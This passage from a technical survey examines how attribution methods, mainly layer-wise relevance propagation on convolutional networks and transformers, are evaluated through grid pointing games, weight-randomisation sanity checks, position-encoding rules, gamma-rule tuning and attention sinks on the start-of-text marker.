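A third design requires the evaluator to know only what the model cannot use. In the grid pointing game, the evaluator joins four pictures of different classes into a two-by-two grid and computes a map for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside that class's picture, so a uniform map gets 0.25.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that if two of the pictures show different breeds of dog, fur in one may raise the score for the breed in the other, so a map that highlights both dogs may be right. They therefore process the pictures separately and give each its own classifier. Each classifier's output then depends only on its own picture, so any attribution to the other three must be an error. They also put pictures of the same class in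 two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

Grad-CAM made this mistake and highlighted both copies. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP were nearly perfect, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected picture is exactly zero. However, Rao and colleagues show that rewriting the network in an equivalent form can make LRP assign high relevance to pixels with no influence, because LRP is not implementation invariant. They call a good score necessary but not sufficient, since the test does not measure how a map distributes its scores within the correct picture.

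On the ordinary grid, where the pictures can influence one another, LRP with the gamma rule localised poorly at the pixel level when $\gamma$ was 0.01 or below and very well when it was 0.25 or above. Rao and colleagues suggest that a large $\gamma$ suppresses negative contributions during the backward pass, so the input map largely keeps the signs assigned near the output. The measure counts only positive attribution, so this suppression raises the score. LRP's good localisation may therefore come partly from leaving out counterevidence that the model used.

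Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers to future work. Disconnecting the pictures in the grid would matter at least as much for these models, because every patch in a standard vision transformer can attend to every other. Attribution in the wrong picture of an ordinary grid may therefore reflect a real influence.

### Transformers with a known algorithm

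Researchers can also write a model's algorithm by hand instead of training the model. The compiler in *Tracr* (2023) translates programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, into network weights. Readers can then see from the program which tokens the output depends on. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) draws on two current collections, one with 121 programs and one with 86 programs and compiled models meant to be more realistic.

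*Tracr* warns that results on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones. This is a particular concern for relevance propagation because Tracr's models use hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the tokens it selects. When a head selects a single token, AttnLRP's softmax rule passes almost nothing to the queries and keys, so the main feature that distinguishes AttnLRP from CP-LRP would have little effect.

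## Testing whether maps respond to randomised weights

Unlike annotations, planted tokens and compiled programs, a randomisation test doesn't require anyone to know which inputs matter. The evaluator replaces a model's trained weights with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same input and checks whether it has changed. If the map stays the same, it can't reflect anything the model learned.

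### The original test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the test for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Compute the map for a chosen class with the trained model.
2. Reset the layer nearest the output to random weights and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Reset the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole model is random.
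4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A variant of the test resets one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on shuffled labels until the models had memorised the labels, then compared the maps from these models with those from a normally trained model.

The similarity measures included the rank correlation of the scores, with and without taking absolute values, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. A map that stays the same after the weights are randomised is useless for debugging, because it would look no different if training had gone wrong. A map that changes passes the test, but this shows only that it depends on the weights in some way.

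When Inception v3, a convolutional network, was randomised in 17 stages, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no model, so a convincing map is weak evidence about the model. A later paper found a bug that had exaggerated this result for the early layers, but confirmed that guided backpropagation gives the same map when the last layer is random.

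### Multiplying by the input

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. In one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after they had randomised many layers, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with the originals. When they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

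Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, and the input does not change when the weights do. Suppose four pixels of a handwritten digit have values of 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, where 0 is the black background. These are the scores for two sets of made-up random gradients:

| Pixel value | First gradient | Score | Second gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
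| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | −1.1 | −0.99 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.32 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The absolute scores rank the same in both cases and trace the same digit, even though the gradients are unrelated and both nonzero scores change sign. Adebayo and colleagues ran this experiment with real images and random vectors and found that the input's structure dominated the product, especially when many pixels were zero.

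The same applies to relevance propagation, because the contributions $x_iw_{ij}$ in the epsilon rule contain the input. The absolute values of a pixel-level LRP map may therefore mostly show the input image. Taking absolute values also discards the signs, which distinguish evidence from counterevidence and are what randomisation disrupts first.

### Backward rules that lose later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed a more serious problem with some LRP rules, which is that the influence of later layers can fade during the backward pass until the map is nearly the same whichever output it is supposed to explain.

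The clearest case is the $z^+$ rule, the version of the alpha-beta rule that uses only positive contributions ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$). It divides the relevance of each neuron among its inputs in positive shares. One can write the shares for a layer as a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices. Under mild conditions, a long product of this kind approaches a matrix of rank 1:

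$$Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_k^+\;\to\; c\,\gamma^\top,\qquad (c\,\gamma^\top)\,v=(\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

The result is a multiple of the same vector $c$ whatever relevance vector $v$ arrives from the later layers, so those layers can change the map's overall scale or sign but not its pattern.

In a small example with two neurons per layer, the first neuron always sends 60% of its relevance to the first input and 40% to the second, and the second neuron sends 30% and 70%. Suppose "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and "dog" on the second.

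| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.300, 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.444, 0.556 | 0.417, 0.583 |
| 5 | 0.430, 0.570 | 0.428, 0.572 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30% of what it was. Negative shares can prevent this. If the first neuron sent shares of 2 and −1 and the second sent −1 and 2, the difference would triple at every layer. The epsilon rule produces noise in the same way, so negative shares keep the classes distinct but make the maps harder to read.

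Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and checked how closely the vectors aligned as they moved back through the layers.

| LRP rule | Does the influence of later layers fade? |
|---|---|
| Basic rule (epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=0$) | No |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | Yes, in theory and in measurements |
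| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | Yes, in measurements |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Basic rule in the final dense layers, alpha-beta in the convolutional layers | Yes on ResNet-50; on VGG-16 later layers still affect coarse brightness |

DeepLIFT was the only modified backward method outside the LRP family without this problem. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this went unnoticed because most test images contain a single kind of object, so a map that outlines the object looks right for any class.

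*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) likewise found that a bird was still visible in LRP maps of VGG-16 after several blocks had been randomised. The bird became much fainter when the classes competed for each pixel. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show the input information used in a decision and do not score the inputs. The maps may therefore still be useful as pictures, but someone who wants to know how much each patch contributed to a logit needs the scores.

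The proof does not cover the epsilon rule, and Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule, which is the better choice for vision transformers. The gamma rule approaches the $z^+$ rule as $\gamma$ grows, so a high $\gamma$ that cleans up a map may also make it less specific to the class. This seems a good reason to compare the maps for two classes when tuning $\gamma$.

### Noise passes the test

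Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change when weights are randomised. Several of them had helped to introduce LRP. On three convolutional networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods under randomisation but clearly better in an occlusion test that replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies.

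One cause of the discrepancy is noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, the part of SSIM that compares their patterns is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero on average and the fraction is close to zero. A method that ignored the model and drew new random numbers every time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Rank correlation has the same weakness. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage that has nothing to do with explaining the model.

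This is a convincing argument against using the test for rankings, but it does not rebut Sixt and colleagues, whose comparison of "cat" and "spaniel" used one trained model with no random weights. The occlusion results don't rebut them either, because on photographs of a single object, a map that outlines the object will score well even if it would be the same for every class.

### What randomising from the top leaves in place

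Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure, because the test leaves the lower layers trained until the end. They kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest five times and computed LRP maps. Both before and after randomisation, faces, a hat and the outline of a fish stood out, while grass and the surface of a lake got little relevance. If the first 12 layers don't respond to the grass, the layers above can't depend on it, whether their weights are trained or random.

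Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose a neuron has $n_L$ inputs with large activations and $n_S$ inputs with small ones, and every large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. The weights are random with a mean of zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

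For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3%. It rises to 25% with 100 small activations for every large one, so the effect is weaker when large activations are rare. The proof covers only a single neuron, but the VGG-16 maps suggest the effect holds for whole networks.

Skip connections, the convolutional counterpart of a transformer's residual connections, preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class logits still correlated strongly with their original values, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map barely changed, as it should have, since the model's outputs were still similar.

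Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation affects a map at all. This is sensible, but evaluators must still judge how large a change counts as an effect, since even a similarity of 0.95 to the original map after complete randomisation is technically a change.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their first version reduces noise by averaging maps over slightly different inputs before comparing them. With $E(x,f)$ for the map of input $x$ under model $f$, $\hat f$ for the randomised model and $\eta_i$ for random noise, the score is

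$$q_{\text{smooth}}=\rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x+\eta_i,f),\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x+\eta_i,\hat f)\right)$$

where $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. They recommend $N=50$ and randomising from the input upwards, so that trained lower layers can't pass their activations on.

Averaging made the gradient methods look worse, as Binder and colleagues would have predicted, and hardly affected guided backpropagation or LRP with the $z^+$ rule. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

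The second version needs only two maps, one from the trained model and one from a completely random one, and does not compare them directly. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log p_b,\qquad q_{\text{efficient}}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the two maps and $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. A random model should give a more disordered map, so a higher value is better. Suppose a trained model's map has ten scores, eight near zero and one in each of two other bins. Its entropy is 0.64. If the random model's scores divide 4, 3 and 3, the entropy is 1.09 and the result is 0.70. A method that always returns noise produces maps with about the same entropy for both models, so its result is correctly near zero.

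However, the histogram does not record where the scores are. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel without changing its value, the result would be zero even though the map had changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods and random scores on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a small network for two sets of simple images. No method ranked first in every case. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Random scores ranked lower than in the original test, but in some cases LRP with the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them. Every method's maps changed to some degree under randomisation, so all the methods passed the simple yes-or-no test.

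They also rated each test's reliability by checking whether its results stayed stable under minor disturbances of the input or model and changed under severe ones. In all 16 combinations of dataset, model and group of methods, one of the revised versions was rated more reliable than the original. But the best ratings were only 0.55 to 0.74 out of 1, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

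### Text

All of these experiments used images. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the cascading test on BERT, which they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. They used integrated gradients with and without the factor $(x_i-\tilde x_i)$, the input minus the baseline. On Inception, the version with this factor kept about twice as much structural similarity as the one without. On BERT, the median similarity was close to zero for both versions, so integrated gradients passed the test even with the factor.

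They attribute this to how people make maps for text. A pixel's value means something by itself, but the individual entries of a word embedding do not, so people usually add up an embedding's scores to get one score per token. After randomisation, positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, and little of the input's pattern remains.

Part of the contrast may come from the choice of measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which depends on signs, for text. Signed rank correlation on the images also fell to about zero after they randomised the last layer, with or without the multiplication.

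LRP maps for text sum relevance over embedding entries, so the input should influence them less than it influences pixel-level maps. Summing the scores within each patch should have a similar effect for a vision transformer. A map that fails the randomisation test at the pixel level may therefore pass when it is scored by patch, which an evaluator could check by reporting both results.

### Relevance propagation on transformers

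Published randomisation tests of LRP on transformers are scarce. The most informative is in *Playing the network backward*, which randomised ViT-B/16 from the output down. It used an alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ and held the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. Even after complete randomisation, the maps had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. This result fits what Sixt and colleagues found for the same values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on convolutional networks. It is weaker evidence about CP-LRP with the epsilon or gamma rule, because the high correlation may come from the alpha-beta rule used for linear layers.

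*Playing the network backward* also compared the paths that relevance took through the trained and randomised models. It treats the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths from the output to the input, and measures the distance between the two models' distributions. The distributions were about as far apart as those of unrelated random models, even though the maps still looked alike. Combining the paths into one score per pixel removed much of the rule's response to the new weights, so the rule still fails for a user who sees only the map.

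Nishankar and colleagues report a better result for their extension of CP-LRP to newer vision transformers, which produced maps that depended on the trained weights in a randomisation check. Two methods outside the LRP family have also passed. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of DeiT-small and found that its attention-based maps degraded severely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low correlations between maps before and after randomisation for a vision transformer designed to be interpretable.

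For AttnLRP, we can at least predict how the architecture would affect the test. Residual connections matter most when the evaluator resets one block at a time. In a 12-block model, resetting only the last block leaves the embedding and the output of the other 11 blocks in the final vector. If the new random weights are small, the logit hardly changes, so the map should hardly change either. A cascading test avoids this by resetting the final matrix first, which scrambles the logits. However, the vector that enters this matrix still comes from trained weights, so its largest entries will probably still receive the most relevance, with random signs.

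Normalisation would partly have the opposite effect. Binder and colleagues' argument relies on some regions having much stronger activations than others. A transformer normalises each token's vector separately before each block, which removes most of the differences in overall size between patches. Strongly activated patches should therefore have less of an advantage inside the blocks than in a convolutional network, although the residual connections still carry the original sizes around the blocks. Each normalisation layer's scale and shift are also trained weights, so resetting only the large matrices leaves some of what the model learned in place. Adebayo and colleagues also reset Inception's normalisation variables.

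Attention could make AttnLRP look more sensitive to randomised weights than CP-LRP. When the query and key weights are small and random, all the match scores are close to zero and each head attends almost evenly to every token. AttnLRP's softmax rule multiplies by the match score, so almost no relevance reaches the random model's queries and keys. AttnLRP's map would lose a component that CP-LRP's map never had, and would probably change more. This larger change would not show that AttnLRP had described the trained model more accurately.

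## Where relevance propagation loses or distorts relevance

A map can pass a randomisation test and still leave out something the model relied on, such as word order. Attention on its own treats its input as an unordered set, so transformers need position encodings to distinguish "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog". *Revisiting LRP* adds propagation rules for these encodings and argues that without such rules, maps are misleading when a task depends on order.

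### Position vectors added at the input

Many models, including standard vision transformers, add a position vector $P_i$ to each embedding $E_i$ before the first block. The remedy in *Revisiting LRP* is to apply the epsilon rule to this addition, entry by entry:

$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{E_i+P_i+\varepsilon}\,R(E_i+P_i)$$

Suppose a token has the embedding (3, 1) and the position vector (1, −2). Their sum is (4, −1), and its two entries have relevance 2.0 and 1.0.

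| | Vector | Relevance | Total | Positive entries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 1) | (1.5, −1.0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Position | (1, −2) | (0.5, 2.0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum of the two | (4, −1) | (2.0, 1.0) | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The token accounts for 3.0 of the logit, but a map that shows only the embedding's relevance gives it 0.5. In the DeiT vision transformers, position accounted for 16.75% of the relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base.

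Whether this relevance is lost depends on where the backward pass stops. If it stops at the combined vector, the token gets the full 3.0, but the result can't show how much came from position. A pixel-level map has to go one step further back, and because pixels feed only the embedding, it leaves out the position vector's 2.5.

### Position inside attention

Llama and many other language models use rotary encoding instead. In every layer, it rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so their match score depends on the distance between the two tokens. The standard rules treat the rotation as a fixed linear layer and pass all the relevance to the unrotated query or key. No relevance is lost, so the only objection is that position gets no credit.

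*Revisiting LRP* constructs a tiny attention layer without a softmax to show that this can mislead. The match scores depend only on the distance between tokens, and the values are the same constant for every token. Position alone therefore determines the output, and the standard rules give every token a score of zero. The paper calls this map unfaithful. However, replacing one word with another would leave the output unchanged, so zero is a defensible score for the words themselves. The constant also absorbs part of the relevance, as any bias does.

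The proposed rule for rotary encoding treats the rotation matrix as a second factor in a product. With $\tilde Q_i$ and $\tilde K_i$ for the rotated query and key of token $i$, the rotation in each layer gets

$$R(\text{rotation}_i)=\tfrac12R(\tilde Q_i)+\tfrac12R(\tilde K_i)$$

A token's final score adds the positional relevance from every layer to the embedding's relevance, counting only positive entries.

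The rotation gets half of the relevance whatever its angle, even at zero degrees, where it changes nothing. "Positional relevance" in these models is therefore a share of the relevance that AttnLRP had already assigned to queries and keys, so a word that attracts attention because of its meaning also gets positional relevance. This may be why maps of positional relevance alone performed about as well as AttnLRP's maps in the removal tests.

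### Whether position explains the improvement

The language experiments covered Llama 2, a compressed version of it and the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, all trained to classify film reviews, as well as Llama 3 without further training. There were two versions of the removal test, called generation and pruning. These are the results for Llama 2, where a larger area and a smaller squared error are better:

| Map | Generation: area | Generation: error | Pruning: area | Pruning: error |
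|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| Full method | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| Full method without the positive-only step | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

Without the step that collects only positive relevance from each layer, the method does worse than AttnLRP on three of the four scores, so adding positional relevance is not enough to explain the improvement. The obvious control would be AttnLRP with its own negative entries left out, but the paper does not report this. The step also breaks the conservation that the new rules were meant to restore. In the example above, it raises the token's score from 3.0 to 4.0.

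*Revisiting LRP* reports its largest gain on Tiny-LLaMA, where the error was 51.41% lower than AttnLRP's. However, this figure matches the position-only map, whose error was 3.918 against 8.065 for AttnLRP. The full method's error was 4.915, which is 39% lower than AttnLRP's. In the pruning test on the same model, the full method was slightly worse than AttnLRP (4.082 against 4.030). On Llama 3, the full method reduced the error by about 8% on multiple-choice questions and 3% on next-word prediction.

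The evidence from DeiT is more favourable. AttnLRP sometimes did better when the most relevant patches were removed first, but the full method had a wider gap between the two removal curves in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.5 percentage points. The full method's maps also matched object outlines better, raising intersection over union by 1.3 points for Base, 1.7 for Small and 3.1 for Tiny. These experiments also used the positive-only step, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from position.

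### Why deep vision transformers produce noisy maps

In a deep network, positive and negative shares of relevance can grow from layer to layer while their sum stays the same. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) gives a formula for this growth under the gamma rule. Let $c$ be the size of a neuron's negative contributions divided by the size of its positive ones, with $c$ below 1. For each unit of relevance that reaches the neuron, the absolute sizes of the shares it passes on add up to

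$$1+\frac{2c}{1-c+\gamma}$$

If $c$ is 0.5 in every layer, the absolute relevance can grow at most this much:

| $\gamma$ | One layer | Twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (epsilon rule) | 3.00 | 531,441 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | about 26,000 |
| 1 | 1.67 | about 460 |
| 10 | 1.10 | about 3 |

These are upper limits, and real maps stay well below them because shares from different neurons partly cancel. But they show why a modest $\gamma$ makes such a difference in a deep model, and why it is tempting to set $\gamma$ too high. According to the same paper, too high a $\gamma$ quickly produces maps that are very stable but have low sensitivity. This fits what Sixt and colleagues found for the $z^+$ rule, which is the limit of the gamma rule as $\gamma$ grows.

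The formula assumes that the neuron's output is positive. In a transformer, many outputs are negative, and the details of the rule then matter. Achtibat and colleagues boost whichever contributions have the same sign as the output. Nishankar and colleagues use a version without this distinction, which boosts positive weights. With positive inputs, a neuron that receives contributions of +9 and −10 would pass on these shares:

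| $\gamma$ | Boost positive weights | Boost the output's sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9, 10 | −9, 10 |
| 0.1 | −99, 100 | −4.5, 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 9, −8 | −2.6, 3.6 |

Under the simpler version, a small $\gamma$ makes the noise ten times worse and a slightly larger one reverses the signs, because the divisor passes through zero at $\gamma=1/9$. Two papers can therefore use different versions of "the gamma rule" with the same $\gamma$ and get different maps.

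### How much depends on gamma

Nishankar and colleagues found that localisation depended on $\gamma$ in every vision transformer they examined, so the final map "rests on a choice the theory does not determine". On Swin and PVT-v2, which process images at several resolutions, $\gamma$ affected only the map's appearance. On EfficientViT-B2 it also affected total relevance, which grew sharply as $\gamma$ approached zero and recovered only at the largest value they tried.

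Using the gamma rule in more layers can lower faithfulness. *MambaLRP* (2024) tested the rule on Vision Mamba, an image model that does not use attention, by switching it on and off in three types of layer. The faithfulness score was 4.684 with the basic rule everywhere, 4.196 with the gamma rule in all three types, and 4.715 with the gamma rule only in the convolutions. The best setting was barely better than using no gamma rule, whereas the rule helped a great deal on the vision transformer ViT-B-16.

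The settings for ViT-B-16 came from a search in which Achtibat and colleagues used their own removal test to compare the epsilon, gamma, $z^+$ and alpha-beta rules in four types of layer. The best combination for both CP-LRP and AttnLRP was $\gamma=0.25$ for convolutions, $\gamma=0.05$ for linear layers outside attention, and the epsilon rule for linear layers inside attention.

Choosing a method's settings with the same score used to evaluate it can inflate the result in two ways. First, the chosen settings may have scored best by chance on the images used. This is a minor concern here, because picking the highest-scoring of a few hundred equally good settings would typically add about three standard errors, or 0.06, and the gamma rule raised CP-LRP's score by 3.53. Second, and more seriously, the search may find maps that exploit the test itself, for example by placing black pixels where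 they most disrupt the model's predictions. Using more images would not fix this. A fairer procedure would choose the settings with one test and compare methods with another, using different images and a different replacement for missing pixels.

### Automatic search

Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, replace the search over a few fixed values with an evolutionary algorithm. It draws many candidate settings at random, scores the resulting maps, and shifts the next round of candidates towards the best ones. Each layer can get its own value. They tuned the settings for VGG-16 on 64 ImageNet pictures. The three target measures were faithfulness, sparseness (how concentrated the map is) and sensitivity to small changes in the picture. They then used the same three measures to compare the tuned rules with other methods:

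| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |
| Tuned epsilon rule | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Tuned alpha-beta rule | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |

The faithfulness column can't be right as described, which casts doubt on the tuned alpha-beta rule's apparently large improvement. Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1. The absolute value is also a poor target, because a map with every sign reversed would score just as well. The tuned epsilon rule's maps are the most concentrated in the table and also the least faithful, so a search that rewards concentrated maps can make them worse as explanations.

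The method is not restricted to convolutional networks. For a vision transformer, though, the search would need a better measure of faithfulness, because its current measure is the masking test that gave Nishankar and colleagues only noise.

### Averaging many maps

Another way to reduce noise is to average LRP maps over many slightly altered copies of an input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, work out how many copies this takes. The average approaches its long-run value at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of maps, so halving the error takes four times as many. To keep the error of any one score below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

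$$m=\frac{(z_u-z_l)^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

where $z_l$ and $z_u$ are the lowest and highest values the score can take.

If the output's relevance is 1 and every layer uses the $z^+$ rule, all scores lie between 0 and 1, and 738 maps are enough to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% probability. With the alpha-beta rule at $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the possible range quadruples with every layer, so the same guarantee in a 12-layer network would take more than $10^{17}$ maps. Far fewer would normally be enough, but we can't determine how many from the theory.

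For both rules, the guarantee does not depend on the size of the model's weights, unlike the equivalent result for gradients. This is an advantage for stability but, less reassuringly, the paper also offers it as the explanation for why LRP maps respond so little to randomised weights. The theory does not cover the settings that matter most here. It applies to networks without attention, and its result for the gamma rule requires $\gamma$ to be above 1, whereas the values chosen for vision transformers were 0.25 and 0.05.

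Averaging removes only random error. If a rule omits position or sends too much relevance to one token, it does so in every copy, and the average has the same fault.

### Relevance on the start-of-text marker

Most language models read a special marker before the first word of a text, and attribution often collects on it. CP-LRP assigned it a lot of relevance in the passage about Mount Everest. *ADAG* (2026), which traces how neurons in Llama 3.1 affect one another, found that most attribution in later layers went to the marker, and excluded it from its analysis. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes the marker along with other tokens that only structure the text. Excluding the marker makes maps easier to read, but hides a real influence if the model depends on it.

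There is good evidence that models depend on the start-of-sequence marker. Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this keeps heads from mixing information between tokens too much. Removing the marker from the input of a model trained with it eliminated the sink and greatly reduced performance. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) adds that the first token's value vectors are unusually small, so a head that has no useful information to add can attend to the marker and output almost nothing.

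Relevance propagation represents this role badly. Suppose a head gives the marker a weight of 0.9 and a word a weight of 0.1, from match scores of 2.2 and 0, and their values are 0.1 and 2. The output is 0.29. In this example, the marker matters because it keeps the output small. Removing it and recomputing attention raises the output to 2, so the marker's leave-one-out score is −1.71. CP-LRP gives the marker +0.09, because it counts only the marker's weighted value. AttnLRP gives it −0.05, which has the right sign but is far too small in magnitude.

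The small values also make it puzzling that so much relevance ends up on the marker. A likely reason is that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the marker, which comes first, can attend only to itself. Relevance that reaches the marker in any layer therefore stays there, while relevance on other tokens can keep moving towards the start. If each of 32 layers sent 3% of the remaining relevance to the marker, it would end up with 62% of the total. The marker's vectors are also the same for every text, so its relevance resembles the share that a bias absorbs. This relevance may be a correct part of the total but still reveal little about a particular text.

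Experiments that move or alter the marker give mixed results. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the marker with the 16th token in three models. A sink formed at the marker's new position and another at the first position, whatever token stood there. Deleting the marker may therefore understate its role, because the next token can partly take over. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads by how much they attend to the marker and compares these scores with how removing each head affects performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. If removing the highest-scoring heads does little harm, little relevance should pass through them.

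*BOS Summary* (2026) changed the marker's attention in a single layer so that its vector depended on the prompt. In all five combinations of model and input type, attention then shifted from the marker to the prompt, and performance improved. This suggests that some of the usual attention to the marker is unnecessary. But the change also gave the marker new information, so the result does not show whether that information or the shift in attention improved performance.

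For an ordinary map, it seems best to report the marker's score separately. If it is deleted, the remaining scores no longer add up to the logit, and rescaling them to restore the sum assigns words relevance that was not propagated to them. Another option is to explain the difference between two logits, as Arras and colleagues did for verb forms. This cancels whatever the marker adds equally to both.

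## Using a relevance-propagation map as the yardstick

An LRP map takes only one backward pass, which makes it a convenient reference for other attribution methods. The evaluator compares two maps of the same input and doesn't have to remove tokens, collect annotations or randomise weights. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and recommend abandoning it. They argue that a ranking captures so little of a model's behaviour that several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if a prediction depends on two words that contradict each other, it is unclear which should rank higher.

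Agreement is the right test of whether a new program reproduces the maps of an established LRP toolbox. For other purposes, its value depends on how the evaluator compares the maps and how good the reference is.

### Preparing the maps

The map being evaluated and the reference map must explain the same output. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* attributes the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a correct one, to find out why a language model scored the wrong token higher. For 12 failures, it repeated the calculation with three other pairs of tokens. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that most supported the error stayed the same. AttnLRP produced all of these maps, so explaining a different output can change about a quarter of the top ten even when the method is the same.

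The maps also need scores for the same units. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, for instance, adds the scores of the word fragments in a gene's name.

Dividing a map by a positive number changes neither its ranking nor its correlation with another map, but other common steps can change the comparison. Dividing by the total reverses every sign if the total is negative. *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of models for brain-wave (EEG) recordings, divides each map by the 99th percentile of its absolute scores and clips the results at ±1, which hides how far the largest scores exceed the rest. It then takes absolute values, so evidence for and against a prediction looks the same.

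A start-of-text marker can dominate the comparison. Suppose one map gives the words of "Thin plot but superb acting" scores of −0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3, 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.6. The correlation is −0.19. If both maps also give the marker a score of 8, the correlation rises to 0.91, although the word scores are unchanged. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* leaves such tokens out when it normalises its maps.

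### How the measures disagree

For a map $m$ and a reference $r$, the Pearson correlation is

$$\rho(m,r)=\frac{\sum_i(m_i-\bar m)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks of the token scores. Kendall's is the share of token pairs that both maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

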